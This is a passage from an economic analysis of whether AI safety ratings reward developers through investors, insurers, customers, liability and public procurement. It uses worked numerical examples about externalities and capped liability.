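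An investor who understands the risks may still prefer a company that takes them. Suppose a fund invests $10 million in a developer that has a 20% chance of making the stake worth $100 million and will otherwise fail. Skipping some safety work raises the chance of success to 22% but adds a 1% chance of a disaster that destroys the company and does $1 billion of damage to other people. On average, skipping the work gains the fund about $1.8 million, after subtracting about $0.2 million for the chance of disaster, and costs everyone else $10 million. The fund could use even a perfectly accurate safety rating to find the company that skips the work.

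Stock market investors could also reward a good rating by paying more for a developer's shares. But the share prices of Alphabet and Meta, for example, depend on advertising and many other things. There seems to be no published evidence that an AI safety rating has moved any developer's share price.

A modest effect of safety grades on share prices would be hard to detect. If a company's shares typically move by 3% a day for other reasons, and a change of grade moves them by 0.5%, a researcher would need about 144 changes of grade to be reasonably sure of the effect. The AI Safety Index covers nine companies, only some of which have listed shares. Shareholders may therefore care about safety even if no one can prove it, but a developer's managers could not see the reward either.

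### Insurers

An insurer has the most direct reason to care whether a rating is accurate, because it pays when the rating is wrong. Suppose a company that uses uncertified AI agents has a 2% chance each year of a $10 million claim, and a company that uses certified agents has a 1% chance. Their expected claims are $200,000 and $100,000 a year, so an insurer could offer the second company an annual discount of up to $100,000. Thousands of small companies could then compare premiums without having to understand the certificate.

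There seems to be no published evidence that any insurer's premiums for AI risks depend on a safety rating or label, or that a better rating has made cover easier to get. An insurer could require an assessment before offering cover, but that would not show how much safety the assessment adds. To set a discount for a better rating, the insurer would need claims data. If it covered two groups of 500 companies with different ratings, and expected ten claims a year from one group and five from the other, it would need about three years of data to be fairly confident that the difference was not due to chance, and by then developers would probably have replaced the models several times.

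Insurers can start with a judgment of the risk instead of data and adjust it as claims arrive. That works for common problems, such as an agent that deletes a customer's files. For a harm that has never happened, insurers have to rely on the same uncertain tests as everyone else.

### When other people bear the harm

Suppose the standard version of a model causes $100 of expected harm a year for each customer, and only $10 of this falls on the customer. A safer version would halve all the harm but cost $20 more.

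| Expected harm per customer | To the customer | To other people | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | $10 | $90 | $100 |
| Safer model | $5 | $45 | $50 |
| Harm avoided | $5 | $45 | $50 |

The safer model is worth buying for society as a whole, because it avoids $50 of harm for $20. But it saves the customer only $5, so a customer who considers only its own costs will not buy it. Economists call harm to people outside a sale an externality. The customer buys the safer model only if

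customer's share of the harm × harm avoided > extra cost

Here customers would have to bear more than 40% of the harm for the safer model to be worth the extra $20 to them, and they bear 10%. This would be true even if the label were perfectly accurate and every customer understood it. Accurate information could also reduce sales of the safer model, because customers who wrongly believed that all the harm would fall on them would pay the extra $20 until they learned otherwise.

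This argument applies to some AI risks much more than to others. If an agent's mistakes mostly damage the customer's own files, the customer might bear 80% of the harm. The safer model would then save the customer $40, so the customer would be willing to pay $20 for it. The respondents who would pay $11.20 a month to keep reviewers out of their conversations were also protecting themselves. But when a model helps a stranger make a weapon or break into a hospital's network, the ordinary customer bears almost none of the harm. Labels are therefore likely to earn the smallest premium for the severe risks that worry many AI safety raters most.

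Customers may also care about harm to strangers, just as some people buy products with fair-trade labels. A customer who gave that harm a third as much weight as harm to itself would value the safer model at $20 more ($5 + $15), just enough to cover the cost. But a developer usually makes one model for millions of customers, and no single purchase decides how safe that model is. Even a customer who cares can reasonably think that its extra $20 will make no difference.

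### Liability, insurance and public procurement

Courts could make the developer or its customer pay for harm to strangers, so that the price reflects that harm. In the example, choosing the safer model saves the two of them $5 together, plus any compensation they would otherwise have paid. If victims recover more than a third of their losses on average, the total saving exceeds $20, and the safer model becomes the cheaper choice even for people who don't care about strangers.

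A hospital that suffers a cyberattack may never discover that the attacker used an AI model, let alone which one. Even if it does, the developer can argue that the attacker was to blame. A safety label could help the hospital's case if courts treated a missing or failed assessment as evidence that the developer was careless, but they might also treat a weak certificate as proof of care.

Liability is weakest for the largest harms, because no company can pay more than it has. Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage, an expected harm of $100 million a year. A developer worth $50 billion can lose no more than that, so even if courts never made a mistake, the risk would cost its owners only $5 million a year. If removing the risk cost $20 million a year, society would gain $80 million, but the owners would lose $15 million.

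Insurance makes managers pay now, through premiums, for the risk of a future lawsuit. It also gives the insurer a reason to check on the developer, and the insurer can use a safety label when setting the premium. But a liability policy covers only what the developer could owe, so the premium doesn't reflect harms for which the developer isn't legally liable. Policies also cap the payout. If a disaster that would do $1 trillion of harm has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year, a $1 billion policy against it would have an expected payout of $100,000 a year, a thousandth of the expected harm. Even a large discount on that premium would not pay for much safety work. A government could require more cover, but only as much as insurers could provide.

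Insurance can give developers less reason to be careful if the insurer cannot tell safe ones from unsafe ones, because both then pay the same premium. An accurate rating is therefore more useful where liability and insurance already exist than on its own.

Governments can also reward safety through their own purchases, since they have a reason to care about harm to citizens who never bought the product. Suppose the developer in the earlier example has 10 million customers, so the safety improvement costs it $200 million a year, and a government holds 1 million of the licences. The other 9 million customers would pay $5 each for the improvement, or $45 million. The government would have to make up the remaining $155 million, either by paying $155 more for each licence or by refusing to buy from developers without the label. Refusing would work if the government's contracts bring the developer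 more than $155 million a year in profit. The improvement avoids $500 million of harm, so society would gain $300 million after subtracting its cost.

Few purchasing departments would pay $155 extra per licence out of their own budgets for a benefit that mostly goes to the public, so refusing to buy unlabelled models is probably more realistic. At least one capable supplier would have to qualify, or the government would face pressure to waive the rule. A developer could also sell a safer version to the government and the old one to everyone else. To protect the wider public, the contract would have to require the label for every version of the model the developer sells.
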